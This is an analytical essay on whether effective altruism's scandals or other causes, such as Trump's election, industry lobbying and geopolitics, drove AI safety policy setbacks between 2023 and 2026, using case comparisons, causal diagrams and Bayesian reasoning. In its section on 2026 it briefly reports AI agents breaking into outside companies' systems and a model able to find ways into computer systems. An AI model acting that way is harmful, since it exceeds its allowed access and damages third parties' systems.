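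However, the French and British governments were already changing course before Trump won. In late 2023, France joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for general-purpose models in the AI Act, about 18 months after France itself had proposed covering them. In the meantime, a French company, Mistral, had raised €105 million to build such models. One of its co-founders, Cédric O, was a former minister and an early member of President Emmanuel Macron's party. He warned that the Act "could kill Mistral" if it cost too much to comply with. Protecting a national champion was reason enough for the French government to change its position, whatever it thought of EA.

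In Britain, the new Labour government delayed the AI bill it had promised. One possible reason, according to Ritchie and colleagues, is that it feared losing foreign investment, especially from the United States. Peter Kyle had called for binding requirements as an opposition spokesman. In government, he had to deal with companies that he said were "outspending our entire British state" on innovation. Many governments had similar worries about falling behind. Kraus cites an estimate that the United States had about 75% of the world's AI supercomputing performance and China 15%, leaving about 10% for all other countries.

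Kraus names Trump's influence as the chief cause of the retreat, followed by geopolitical competition, industry pressure and AI's growing record of success. He does not list EA's reputation. He used to work at the Center for AI Policy, a Washington group that advocated AI safety rules, so he was well placed to notice if that reputation had mattered.

These causes are enough to explain a colder tone abroad, and they were all present in Washington too. But the United States went further than Britain, which never repealed a major AI safety policy or turned its government against the people who had asked for one. Either Trump's election or stronger hostility to EA could explain this difference, but we can't tell which by comparing the two countries, because the United States had both.

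### Two bills in California

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later. Scott Wiener wrote both bills, the same companies had the most to lose, and EA's reputation had not recovered in between. If that reputation had been the main reason for the veto, SB 53 should have failed as well. The comparison is limited, though, because the bills also differed in their content, supporters and opponents.

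| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those whose models cost more than $100 million to train | Mainly developers of the most advanced models with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Main duties | Test for dangerous abilities, take reasonable care to prevent harm, be able to switch models off | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days |
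| Penalties | Liability for harm, enforced by the attorney general | Fines of up to $1 million for each violation of the law |
| Other provisions | Whistleblower protection, public computing cluster, outside audits, customer checks at data centers | Whistleblower protection, plans for a public computing cluster |
| Sponsors | Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice, Economic Security California Action | Encode, Economic Security California Action, Secure AI Project |
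| Anthropic | Came to support it after Wiener adopted some of its suggestions | Endorsed it before the final vote |
| Opponents | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator and several Democrats in Congress | Mostly trade groups and investors, in a quieter campaign, while OpenAI asked Newsom to accept federal or European arrangements instead |

The largest change was in what the law required. SB 1047 could have forced a developer to defend its judgment in court after a disaster, whereas SB 53 mainly requires it to publish its safety plans, follow them and report serious incidents. Most leading companies had already promised at the Seoul summit to write such plans, so SB 53 burdened them much less and they had less reason to oppose it.

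Newsom also had political cover that he lacked in 2024. In June 2025, the experts he had asked for advice at the time of the veto published a report recommending transparency, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. Wiener then rewrote SB 53 to fit the report. The Senate had just rejected the moratorium on state AI laws, and with Trump in the White House, a Democratic governor could present a state law as filling a gap left by the federal government.

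The change of sponsors slightly supports the reputational explanation. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the sponsor with the closest ties to the AI safety movement, left. But the Secure AI Project, which joined, also works on catastrophic risk. Encode stayed, and so did Anthropic, whose early links to EA were well known. If Wiener had been trying to hide the movement's involvement from Newsom, he would hardly have left so much of it visible.

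Stigma could still have had a less visible effect by making advocates settle for less. Perhaps a movement with a better reputation could have won liability provisions in 2025. But the veto alone would have given advocates reason to settle for less, and Dean Ball recommended breaking the bill into smaller pieces right after the veto, for reasons unrelated to FTX. Drafts and emails from Wiener's office could show why he left liability out. Until someone publishes them, the contents of the two bills and the strength of the industry's opposition explain the different outcomes well enough. The effects of these two factors are hard to separate, because a weaker bill attracts weaker opposition.

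### 2026 under one administration

The last comparison is between different times under the same president. By 2026 the scandals were more than two years old, and Trump's officials had no obvious new reason to think better of EA. If the reputational explanation is right, they should have kept ignoring warnings they associated with EA, and treated AI safety worse as their hostility grew.

In the spring, the Trump administration started to take warnings about AI seriously. *Platformer*'s *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes the change as of May. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had earlier complained that international efforts to govern AI kept up "a general atmosphere of fear." Then Anthropic produced Mythos, a model so good at finding ways to break into computer systems that the government considered it a national security risk. Officials began discussing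 a formal review of new models before release, and the National Security Agency used Mythos to look for weaknesses in Microsoft's products. The article's writer is engaged to an Anthropic employee and enjoys the irony of the administration's shift, but most of these events don't depend on his interpretation.

The White House also opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access to Mythos from about 50 companies to 120. It had no specific legal power to block the expansion, according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. Anthropic could in theory have refused to comply, but that would have made a bad relationship worse.

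Anthropic's relationship with the administration was bad because the company had refused to let the Pentagon put its models to "all lawful use." The administration had responded by trying to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk," which would keep its products out of government work. In the same months, some officials were working to phase out Anthropic's models while others were trying to get agencies access to Mythos. Officials could evidently dislike a company with roots in EA and still act on the danger it had pointed out.

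On May 21, Trump was due to sign his order on reviewing new models, but he reportedly postponed it after calls from David Sacks and technology executives, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*. Mitchell describes the voluntary order Trump signed on June 2 as narrower than the original plan. But Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, found its text nearly identical to a draft that Politico published on May 22, so the calls may have delayed the order more than they changed it. Dean Ball, who had advised the administration on AI, thought the order was a mistake but still called it "a fairly major win for the safety contingent within the Admin," as quoted in Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*.

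One episode before the June order comes close to a direct test of the effect of EA's reputation. More than 60 Trump loyalists, including his former strategist Steve Bannon, signed a letter from a group called Humans First. They wanted the government to examine and approve the most powerful models before release. Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reports that effective altruists had a role in the group's origins, which made some Trump allies suspect that it was a front for wealthy interests. In the June order, Trump asked for review but did not require approval.

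The missing part was the strict one, which proponents of the reputational explanation can cite as evidence. But Trump had always opposed mandatory rules, and we don't know what Sacks and the executives told him on the phone. A warning that effective altruists were behind the idea would be some of the best evidence yet for the reputational explanation, while arguments about China and costs would show only that industry had better access.

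The spring change was also narrower than it looked, because the administration had come to accept federal testing of dangerous models but not state regulation. *Platformer* reported that officials were pressing Republican legislators in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or drop AI safety bills. The law firm Pillsbury noted that the Justice Department had joined a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against Colorado's law on discrimination by algorithms.

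### The September campaign against EA

In September 2026, Trump and several of his officials turned on people who warned about AI, and this time they named EA. The campaign began after Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Musk and others had called for slower development.

On September 14, Trump declared himself "the Hoax Buster" on his Truth Social network and compared fears of AI to warnings about climate change, according to RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026). ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports that he also said there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers, and that he was enough of a guardrail himself. The quoted posts are about the danger of AI rather than the AI safety movement. The Defense Department, by contrast, posted "Americanism, not effective altruism." Emil Michael, one of its under secretaries,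 told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian," as Scribner reports, and Sacks repeated his line about a "Doomer Industrial Complex."

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused EA of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to "strong arm the United States military into submission," according to Forlini. His accusation seems to be more about the Pentagon's contract dispute with Anthropic than about anything that happened at FTX. By September 17 the campaign included internet memes, and Gold (2026) wrote in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* that the administration was casting effective altruists "as the enemy."

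The following week a memo against EA circulated in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained a copy and reported in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO as face of AI* that it was written by a political adviser to Trump who did not work in the White House. The adviser wrote that EA had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and put "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families." The adviser also brought up abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds, and named Dario and Daniela Amodei among the people who had built the movement's network. The memo mentioned Bankman-Fried too, but did not connect him with these complaints.

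The memo is useful evidence about what EA's stigma consisted of by then. If the fraud had done most of the damage, we would expect an author trying to discredit EA to lead with it. The memo relied much more on EA's beliefs about animals, foreigners and the distant future. Effective altruists had held these beliefs before FTX existed, and many conservatives would have found them strange regardless of the fraud.

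Curi and Caputo also report a rare documented case of lost access. Some months earlier, Anthropic staff had asked about a meeting between Amodei and the president, and White House officials advised against it because, in one official's words, "Dario's a little too weird" for Trump. The quoted remark includes nothing about EA or either scandal. Sources told the reporters that Trump's allies saw Amodei as an easy target because of his politics and his focus on AI safety. A Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company was also hostile, calling EA's beliefs "crazy" and "dangerous."

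The order of events suggests that policy disagreement led to the attacks on EA, rather than the reverse. The administration attacked the movement after AI leaders had asked for a slowdown that Trump did not want. Forlini writes that Trump opposed it because he feared losing ground to China and because it could bring down a stock market that AI shares had lifted. If policy disagreement also led to the attacks in 2025, hostile remarks about EA would increase along with AI safety's defeats even if EA's reputation had caused none of those defeats.

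The attacks did not clearly make policy worse either, since the White House announced its accord with the industry the same month. They also did not calm the public, and EA may have gained from the attention. Peter Singer, a philosopher who helped start the movement, boasted that *The Economist* had put EA on its cover as "this century's biggest idea" (Jamil, 2026, *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it*).

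Too much else happened in 2026 for the comparison to be clean, even with one president throughout:

- **Staff.** Sacks left his post as AI czar in March, shortly before the administration became more receptive to warnings. *Platformer* says he moved to a presidential advisory council, while a commentator quoted in The Week's *The White House’s policy pivot* says he was pushed out. Either way, AI safety's best-placed opponent had lost his main job before the June order, though Trump evidently still took his calls.
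- **AI capabilities.** Mythos gave officials a danger they could test for themselves. Nobody had to trust an EA-funded think tank to see that it could find flaws in widely used software.
- **AI incidents.** Over the summer, AI agents broke into the systems of outside companies. CBS News reported a fourth such incident at Anthropic in September. These events could have increased public concern whatever the administration posted about EA.
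- **Data centers.** By May, anger at them was already setting the administration against some of its own voters. When Trump spoke of a conspiracy against "AI and data centers," he was treating neighbors worried about their electricity bills and people worried about extinction as a single opponent.
- **The midterms.** The September attacks came during a campaign in which Republicans had to defend the administration's closeness to the AI industry, and an unpopular movement of rich Californians made a convenient opponent.

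Even so, a frightening model and perhaps one official's departure were enough to change policy while EA's reputation stayed as bad as before.

The table sets out the four comparisons.

| Comparison | Roughly fixed | What varied | What the reputational explanation predicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, after FTX | US president, British government, industry's interests | EA's reputation fell, and ChatGPT increased attention to AI | Losses, or few gains | Large gains in Britain and the US, with more abroad after the OpenAI crisis |
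| Other countries, 2025 | Year, state of the technology, economic competition | Political importance of EA, direct control by Trump | Setbacks mainly in the US | A colder tone in many countries, but sharper reversals in the US |
| SB 1047 and SB 53 | Author, governor, EA's reputation | Contents, some sponsors, strength of opposition, expert advice, federal politics | Both bills fail | Newsom vetoed the stronger bill and signed the weaker one |
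| Spring and September 2026 | President, EA's past scandals | Mythos, Sacks's job, AI incidents, anger at data centers, the midterms | Officials keep ignoring warnings, and policy worsens as hostility to EA grows | Officials began reviewing models, then attacked EA while keeping much of the new policy |

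## Weighing the causes together

The comparisons are strong evidence against the idea that EA's scandals were enough to defeat AI safety everywhere, but they don't show how much the scandals added to the other causes in Washington in 2025. Of the several writers who have tried to explain the decline, few give FTX or the OpenAI board crisis a large part in it, and most had a stake in the explanation they chose.

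### What other writers blame

In *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, written after Vance's speech in Paris, Leicht doubts that AI safety's main problem is its brand. He argues that in 2023 politicians admitted they knew little about AI and welcomed explanations from experts, who could include warnings. This persuaded Rishi Sunak. By 2025 politicians knew more about AI, and overestimated how much they knew, so they had less use for experts' explanations. They could also look up which side an expert had taken on SB 1047, and many associated AI safety with Biden.

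Leicht thinks advocates had few other ways to make politicians care. Voters approved of safety rules but gave them low priority. Democrats had done enough for AI safety to make Republicans hostile to it, but hardly defended it once they lost power. And the rules were too expensive and politically risky to pass through "Secret Congress," a nickname for the deals the two parties make when the public isn't paying attention.

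EA is relevant to this explanation mainly because it chose early on to be an elite movement with little to offer the general public. Advocates would have had that weakness even if FTX had been an honest business.

Leicht reasons from how politics usually works and offers no interviews or data. He wanted advocates to change their agenda and not just its name, which makes most sense if the name isn't the problem. Lost novelty also can't fully explain the setbacks, because AI safety recovered in 2026, when politicians knew more about AI than ever. By May, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Enters the Political Mainstream & Musk Loses OpenAI Lawsuit* could report that Senator Bernie Sanders had brought American and Chinese researchers together and that the White House was considering oversight of new models. Both events happened, although the center had an obvious interest in reporting good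 news.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, whose map of EA's funding Sacks used in his attack, blames the advocates' extremism. In Techdirt's *2024*, she describes a cycle in which advocates frighten people, politicians respond with strict rules, and the politicians regret it. She collects what advocates said and proposed, such as the Center for AI Safety's proposal to ban open-source models trained with more than 10²³ computing operations, which would have covered Meta's Llama 2. Another proposal was for a 20-year pause in AI development.

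These examples show that some advocates asked for a great deal, but not that officials turned against AI safety because of it. Newsom's veto message only partly fits Weiss-Blatt's explanation, since he complained both that SB 1047 was too strict and that it left out smaller models. Weiss-Blatt writes the newsletter *AI Panic* and had predicted a year earlier that the advocates' campaign might backfire, so she was inclined to see a backlash.

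Other opponents of SB 1047 thought the advocates' evidence was weak. They say legislators at first heard almost entirely from EA-funded groups, because academics and companies saw no need to visit, and grew more optimistic about AI after hearing from other experts. Leicht makes a similar point about novelty, although he is much friendlier to the advocates. People who disagree about whether AI is dangerous evidently agree that the advocates' early success depended on having little competition.

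Palladium's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* argues that the advocates inspired the founding of OpenAI and other leading labs by spreading the belief that superintelligent AI was possible and immensely powerful. If that is right, the advocates contributed to their own defeat by helping to create the companies that later lobbied against them.

Disappointment with AI itself may have added to the losses late in 2025. *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, the introduction to a set of interviews in MIT Technology Review that December, points to talk of an AI bubble and to GPT-5, an OpenAI model that disappointed many people when it came out in August. Sacks declared that "the Doomer narratives were wrong," and Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. Most of the 20 people interviewed saw the disappointment as temporary, which is unsurprising because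 they all study or advocate AI safety and governance. GPT-5 came out too late to explain any losses before August, but it could have made the December order easier to defend.

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (slang for ordinary people), from the spring of 2026, comes closest to blaming EA's reputation. It argues that advocates relied on private meetings with powerful people, that this bred distrust, and that the public can hardly tell AI safety from EA. A former Biden official had told Politico that in Washington, "on the left they think EAs are the devil," while Silicon Valley placed them just to the right of the progressive senator Elizabeth Warren. But the left had little say in the White House in 2025, and Transformer's complaint is about secrecy and elitism rather than fraud. When 17 AI safety experts were asked in a survey in about 2024 what their community had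 got wrong, they made similar complaints, mainly that it was too theoretical and too insular.

Many of the people quoted in the Transformer article want to build a mass movement, so they have reason to say that the elite strategy failed. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht reports that some of them blame the failure on industry lobbying and a hostile administration. He opposes their plan because he fears it would make AI policy more chaotic and partisan.

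The power of industry money also seems to depend on what voters want. Hashim and Irwin (2026) argue in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that the super PAC Leading the Future failed mainly because the summer's AI incidents left it defending positions that voters rejected. It received no new donations in the third quarter of 2026, and Greg Brockman had withdrawn a $25 million gift after OpenAI staff objected. Hashim and Irwin aren't neutral, since they give reporting by their own publication, Transformer, some credit for the staff's anger. The same network had looked formidable a year earlier, when it had more money and fewer voters were angry.

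Scott Wiener has a simpler explanation for the opposition he met. He told Mission Local in September 2026 that critics called people like him "doomers" and "decels" (people who want to slow technology down) and dismissed the risks as science fiction. If he is right, politicians doubted the danger more than they distrusted the people warning about it. Wiener was claiming vindication, but OpenAI's behavior supports him. Its leaders had opposed SB 1047, but they called for a stronger SB 53 after an AI attack that summer.

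Pérez-Urbina credits "powerful technological, commercial, and political forces" together for the move from safety to action, and doesn't try to divide the credit.

Writers who sympathize with AI safety may prefer not to discuss its scandals, so we can't read much into their silence about FTX. Weiss-Blatt's account is more informative because she had every reason to use the fraud against the movement, but she mentions it only briefly and attributes the backlash to what the advocates said and proposed.

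### A causal diagram

In a causal diagram, an arrow shows that one thing affects another. The reputational explanation is a chain of three arrows: the scandals damaged EA's reputation, the damaged reputation reduced advocates' influence, and the reduced influence changed government decisions. Other factors join the chain at different points, and some have more than one role.

| Factor | What it affected, or may have affected | Role |
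|---|---|---|
| Change of president | Decisions | Rival |
| Choice of officials such as Sacks | Decisions | Mediator if the scandals influenced the choice, otherwise part of the change of president |
| Silicon Valley's move towards Trump | EA's reputation and decisions | Confounder, or mediator if the scandals helped cause the move |
| DeepSeek's R1 | Decisions after January 2025 | Rival |
| Race framing | Decisions and attacks on EA | Rival, and confounder where it motivated the attacks |
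| Industry lobbying and gifts | Decisions | Rival, and confounder where the same people also attacked EA |
| Fight over SB 1047 | Advocates' reputation and the strength of their opponents | Confounder |
| Weak public attention | Decisions | Rival, or mediator if the scandals reduced coverage of AI risk |
| Loss of FTX's donations | Advocates' influence | Mediator for the fraud, but not through reputation |
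| Disappointment with GPT-5 | The December order | Rival |

According to Scribner, the administration argued in 2026 that the outlook associated with EA would make America fall behind China. Race framing is a confounder for any official who believed this, because the belief was a reason both to attack EA and to oppose safety rules.

Some of the influence also runs from politics to reputation. According to Forlini, Trump and other opponents of regulation attacked EA in September 2026 to discredit worry about AI before it could turn into law. A causal diagram can't contain a loop, so each item in it needs a date. EA's reputation after the OpenAI crisis could have affected the decisions of 2025, but its reputation after the September 2026 attacks came too late to do so.

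Each decision also needs its own diagram, because the same factor can have opposite effects on different decisions. Ritchie and colleagues report that in 2024 dozens of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, urged Congress to keep the US AI Safety Institute. Industry pressure is therefore a poor explanation for the institute's loss of status in 2025, but it may help explain why the institute survived under another name.

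Ritchie and colleagues also report a view that the term "AI safety" had been "poisoned." They connect the change in American policy partly to Sacks's complaints about "leftist elites," which contributed to a wider conservative campaign against "wokeness." The diagram should therefore include a separate arrow for the stigma attached to the term.

With only one Trump administration to study, researchers have to look for evidence of how each decision was made. If hundreds of similar governments had faced these causes in different combinations, researchers could instead compare those with the same confounders to see what difference reputation made.

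### Hoops and smoking guns

Political scientists call this method process tracing. *A p-value for Process Tracing and other N=1 Studies* (2023) defines it as using observations to judge whether, and how, a cause is connected to an outcome within a single case. Two of its standard tests work in opposite ways:

- **Hoop test.** If the explanation is true, we must find a certain fact. Not finding it eliminates the explanation, but finding it only keeps the explanation alive. A murder suspect must have been in town that night, but so were many other people.
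- **Smoking-gun test.** We would find a certain fact almost only if the explanation were true. Finding it confirms the explanation, but failing to find it proves little. Most murderers are not caught holding the gun.

The paper also draws on the statistician Ronald Fisher. When his colleague Muriel Bristol said she could taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into a cup first, Fisher tested her and asked how likely she was to do so well by guessing. We can similarly ask how likely officials were to attack EA if its reputation made no difference to policy. They were probably quite likely to, since EA was a convenient target for people who already opposed regulation. The attacks are therefore far from conclusive evidence that EA's reputation affected policy.

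The reputational explanation meets the first requirement, timing, because both scandals came before the SB 1047 veto and everything that followed. Some rival explanations fail this test for particular decisions. DeepSeek's R1 came out too late to explain the repeal of Biden's order, and the AI super PACs came too late to explain anything before August 2025.

The stronger claim that EA's bad name was enough to block any AI safety law fails a different hoop test. If it were true, SB 53 could not have become law with Anthropic and Encode supporting it. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* reports that Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon both opposed the moratorium on state AI laws, and that EA's interest in defeating it did not deter them. This leaves the weaker claim that the scandals made some losses more likely or more severe.

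That claim holds for a particular decision only if someone who influenced the decision knew about EA and connected it with the policy. The evidence for this varies a good deal.

| Decision | Evidence that someone influential connected it with EA | Reasons officials gave |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 veto, September 2024 | Opponents publicized the bill's EA backers, but Newsom's view is unknown | Wrong models covered, standards too strict |
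| Repeal of Biden's order, January 2025 | None from before Trump's 2023 pledge | Censorship, barriers to innovation |
| Vance's Paris speech, February 2025 | None, though his Silicon Valley contacts may have mentioned EA | Opportunity, excessive regulation |
| Renaming of the US institute, June 2025 | NIST staff had reportedly objected to Paul Christiano's EA ties in 2024, but Lutnick did not mention EA | Censorship, foreign rules |
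| Order against state AI laws, December 2025 | Sacks had attacked EA the month before | Burdensome state laws |

Only the December order clearly passes this hoop test. The others don't clearly fail it, because officials may have discussed EA in private. In Congress, though, ignorance may have been a bigger obstacle than hostility. An advocate who briefed congressional staff was startled by how many had never heard that AI could cause a catastrophe, and those staff can't have rejected the argument because of FTX.

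Nobody has published conclusive evidence that the scandals led officials to abandon AI safety, such as a message in which an official gave one of them as the reason. There is better evidence for earlier steps in the causal chain. A person working in the movement has said that friendly organizations refused to be publicly associated with it because of the EA brand. That is close to conclusive evidence that allies kept their distance, but it doesn't connect their distance to any government decision.

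In November 2025, Josh Vlasto, the spokesman for Leading the Future, accused Alex Bores of being a tool of the EA movement. He said this to a political reporter, in Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, but the ads for ordinary voters a few weeks later named Bankman-Fried. Vlasto, an experienced strategist, seems to have thought that EA's name would hurt Bores with political insiders, though we don't know whether he was right.

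Evidence of this kind is much stronger for the change of president, at least as an explanation for the repeal of Biden's order, because Trump had publicly promised to repeal it.

The lack of a document showing that reputation influenced officials is only weak evidence that it didn't, because officials rarely write down that they ignored someone because of their associations. If such a document would become public only one time in ten even when reputation had mattered (an invented figure), someone who started at 50% and found no document should lower their probability that reputation mattered only to about 47%.

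### Dividing the credit between two causes

People often ask what share of the setbacks EA's reputation caused. The question may have no single answer, even for someone who knows all the relevant probabilities. The numbers in this example are invented:

| Chance of a setback | No hostile administration | Hostile administration |
|---|---|---|
| EA's reputation intact | 20% | 80% |
| EA's reputation damaged | 50% | 90% |

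Together the two causes raise the chance of a setback from 20% to 90%, or by 70 points. If we add the damaged reputation first, it contributes 30 points and the hostile administration contributes the other 40. If we add the administration first, it contributes 60 points and reputation only 10. Reputation adds less when it comes second because the administration has already raised the chance to 80%, which leaves little room for a further increase.

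Averaging the two orders would give reputation 20 points and the administration 50. These shares add up to the full 70 points, but they don't estimate what would have happened without the scandals.

To answer that, we start from 2025, when both causes were present, and remove only the damaged reputation. The chance falls from 90% to 80%, so the answer is 10 points. Removing only the hostile administration lowers it by 40 points, from 90% to 50%. The two drops add up to less than the 70 points from removing both causes, because in some cases either cause would have been enough by itself.

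The 30-point figure measures how much the scandals would have mattered under an administration that wasn't hostile. The scandals happened before Trump's election, but that isn't a reason to count them first and credit them with 30 points, because happening earlier doesn't make a cause more important.

The answer changes again if the scandals helped produce the hostile administration. Suppose, still with invented numbers, that they raised the chance of a hostile administration from 60% to 70%. Before the election, the chance of a setback would have been 78% with the scandals and 56% without them, a difference of 22 points. Four of those points come from the scandals' effect on who governs, and an analyst who held the administration fixed would miss them. There is no good evidence that the FTX or OpenAI board scandals affected the presidential election, but the same arithmetic would apply if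 they made an appointment such as Sacks's more likely.

### When several clues are really one

A long list of hostile remarks about EA is stronger evidence for the reputational explanation if the remarks are independent of each other.

Researchers can express the strength of a clue as a Bayes factor, which is the probability of seeing the clue if one explanation is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the rival is true. In another invented example, suppose someone starts with even odds that reputation contributed to a decision, then finds three clues, each with a Bayes factor of 1.5 in favor of reputation. If the clues are independent, we multiply the three factors and get odds of about 3.4 to 1, or a probability of 77%. If all three repeat one source, they count as a single clue, and the probability is 60%.

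The difference can decide which explanation looks better. If a fourth, independent clue counts against reputation by 2 to 1, the two probabilities fall to 63% and 43%.

Coverage of the attacks on EA often repeats the same evidence. Sacks relied on Weiss-Blatt's research in a post, and Fortune (2025) reported his post, so these are not three separate signs that EA's reputation affected policy. In the fall of 2026, Gyauch-Lewis, Forlini and Scribner all quoted the same Defense Department post about "Americanism." Their three articles make it very likely that the post existed, but they add little evidence about its effect.

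*A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) raises the more basic problem that researchers who use Bayes factors in case studies seldom have a model for calculating how probable an observation is under each explanation. The 1.5 in the example is a guess, and a critic of EA might reasonably choose 3. The paper recommends stating every assumption and then changing them one at a time, including the extra weight given to a smoking gun, to see whether the conclusion changes.

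The paper deals only with pairs of explanations that can't both be true. EA's reputation and Trump's election could both have contributed to a setback, so treating them as rivals in this way would be a mistake. A researcher would do better to test a narrow claim, such as that Trump would have signed the December order even without the scandals.

### Limits of the evidence

Careful reasoning can't make up for the shortage of cases. The officials who attacked EA by name were nearly all in one country, and many other governments were reacting to that country's policy. AI safety had also faced only one change of president since becoming a major political issue. To separate the two causes properly, we would want to see how a movement with a good reputation fared under Trump and how one with a bad reputation fared under Kamala Harris, but we can't observe either case.

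The timing made the causes harder to separate. Trump's inauguration, Stargate and R1 came almost together at the start of 2025, a period *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) calls "nothing short of tumultuous." Technology companies welcomed Trump's deregulation and became more willing to take risks. More precise dates would help only a little, because officials often work on a decision for months before announcing it, and several of these events could have influenced them in that time.

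Nobody seems to have measured EA's reputation among powerful people before and after the scandals, which is another gap in the evidence. *How has FTX’s collapse affected public perception of EA?* relies on evidence from students, campus organizers and the general public. Only two organizers mentioned FTX when asked how people on campus saw their groups, and both said they had noticed no effect. That is mildly reassuring for EA, but a senator's staff might have reacted quite differently.

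*What Washington Says About AGI* provides more relevant evidence because it scores members of Congress on their views about advanced AI. Most of the members who worried most about existential risk were Democrats, and the most conservative members were more likely to focus only on China. But the scores don't measure what members think of effective altruists. A Republican who talks only about China may distrust them or may never have heard of them.

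The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) reports that 57% of aides surveyed wanted a combination of federal and state AI rules. The same pollster could ask aides whether they trust advice from EA-funded organizations. But a new poll can't show how they would have answered in October 2022, and the administration's own attacks have probably affected their opinions since then.

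Many of the important conversations also took place in private. Elon Musk's lawsuit produced sworn testimony about the OpenAI board crisis, but nobody has testified about why Newsom vetoed SB 1047 or what Sacks told Trump about state AI laws.
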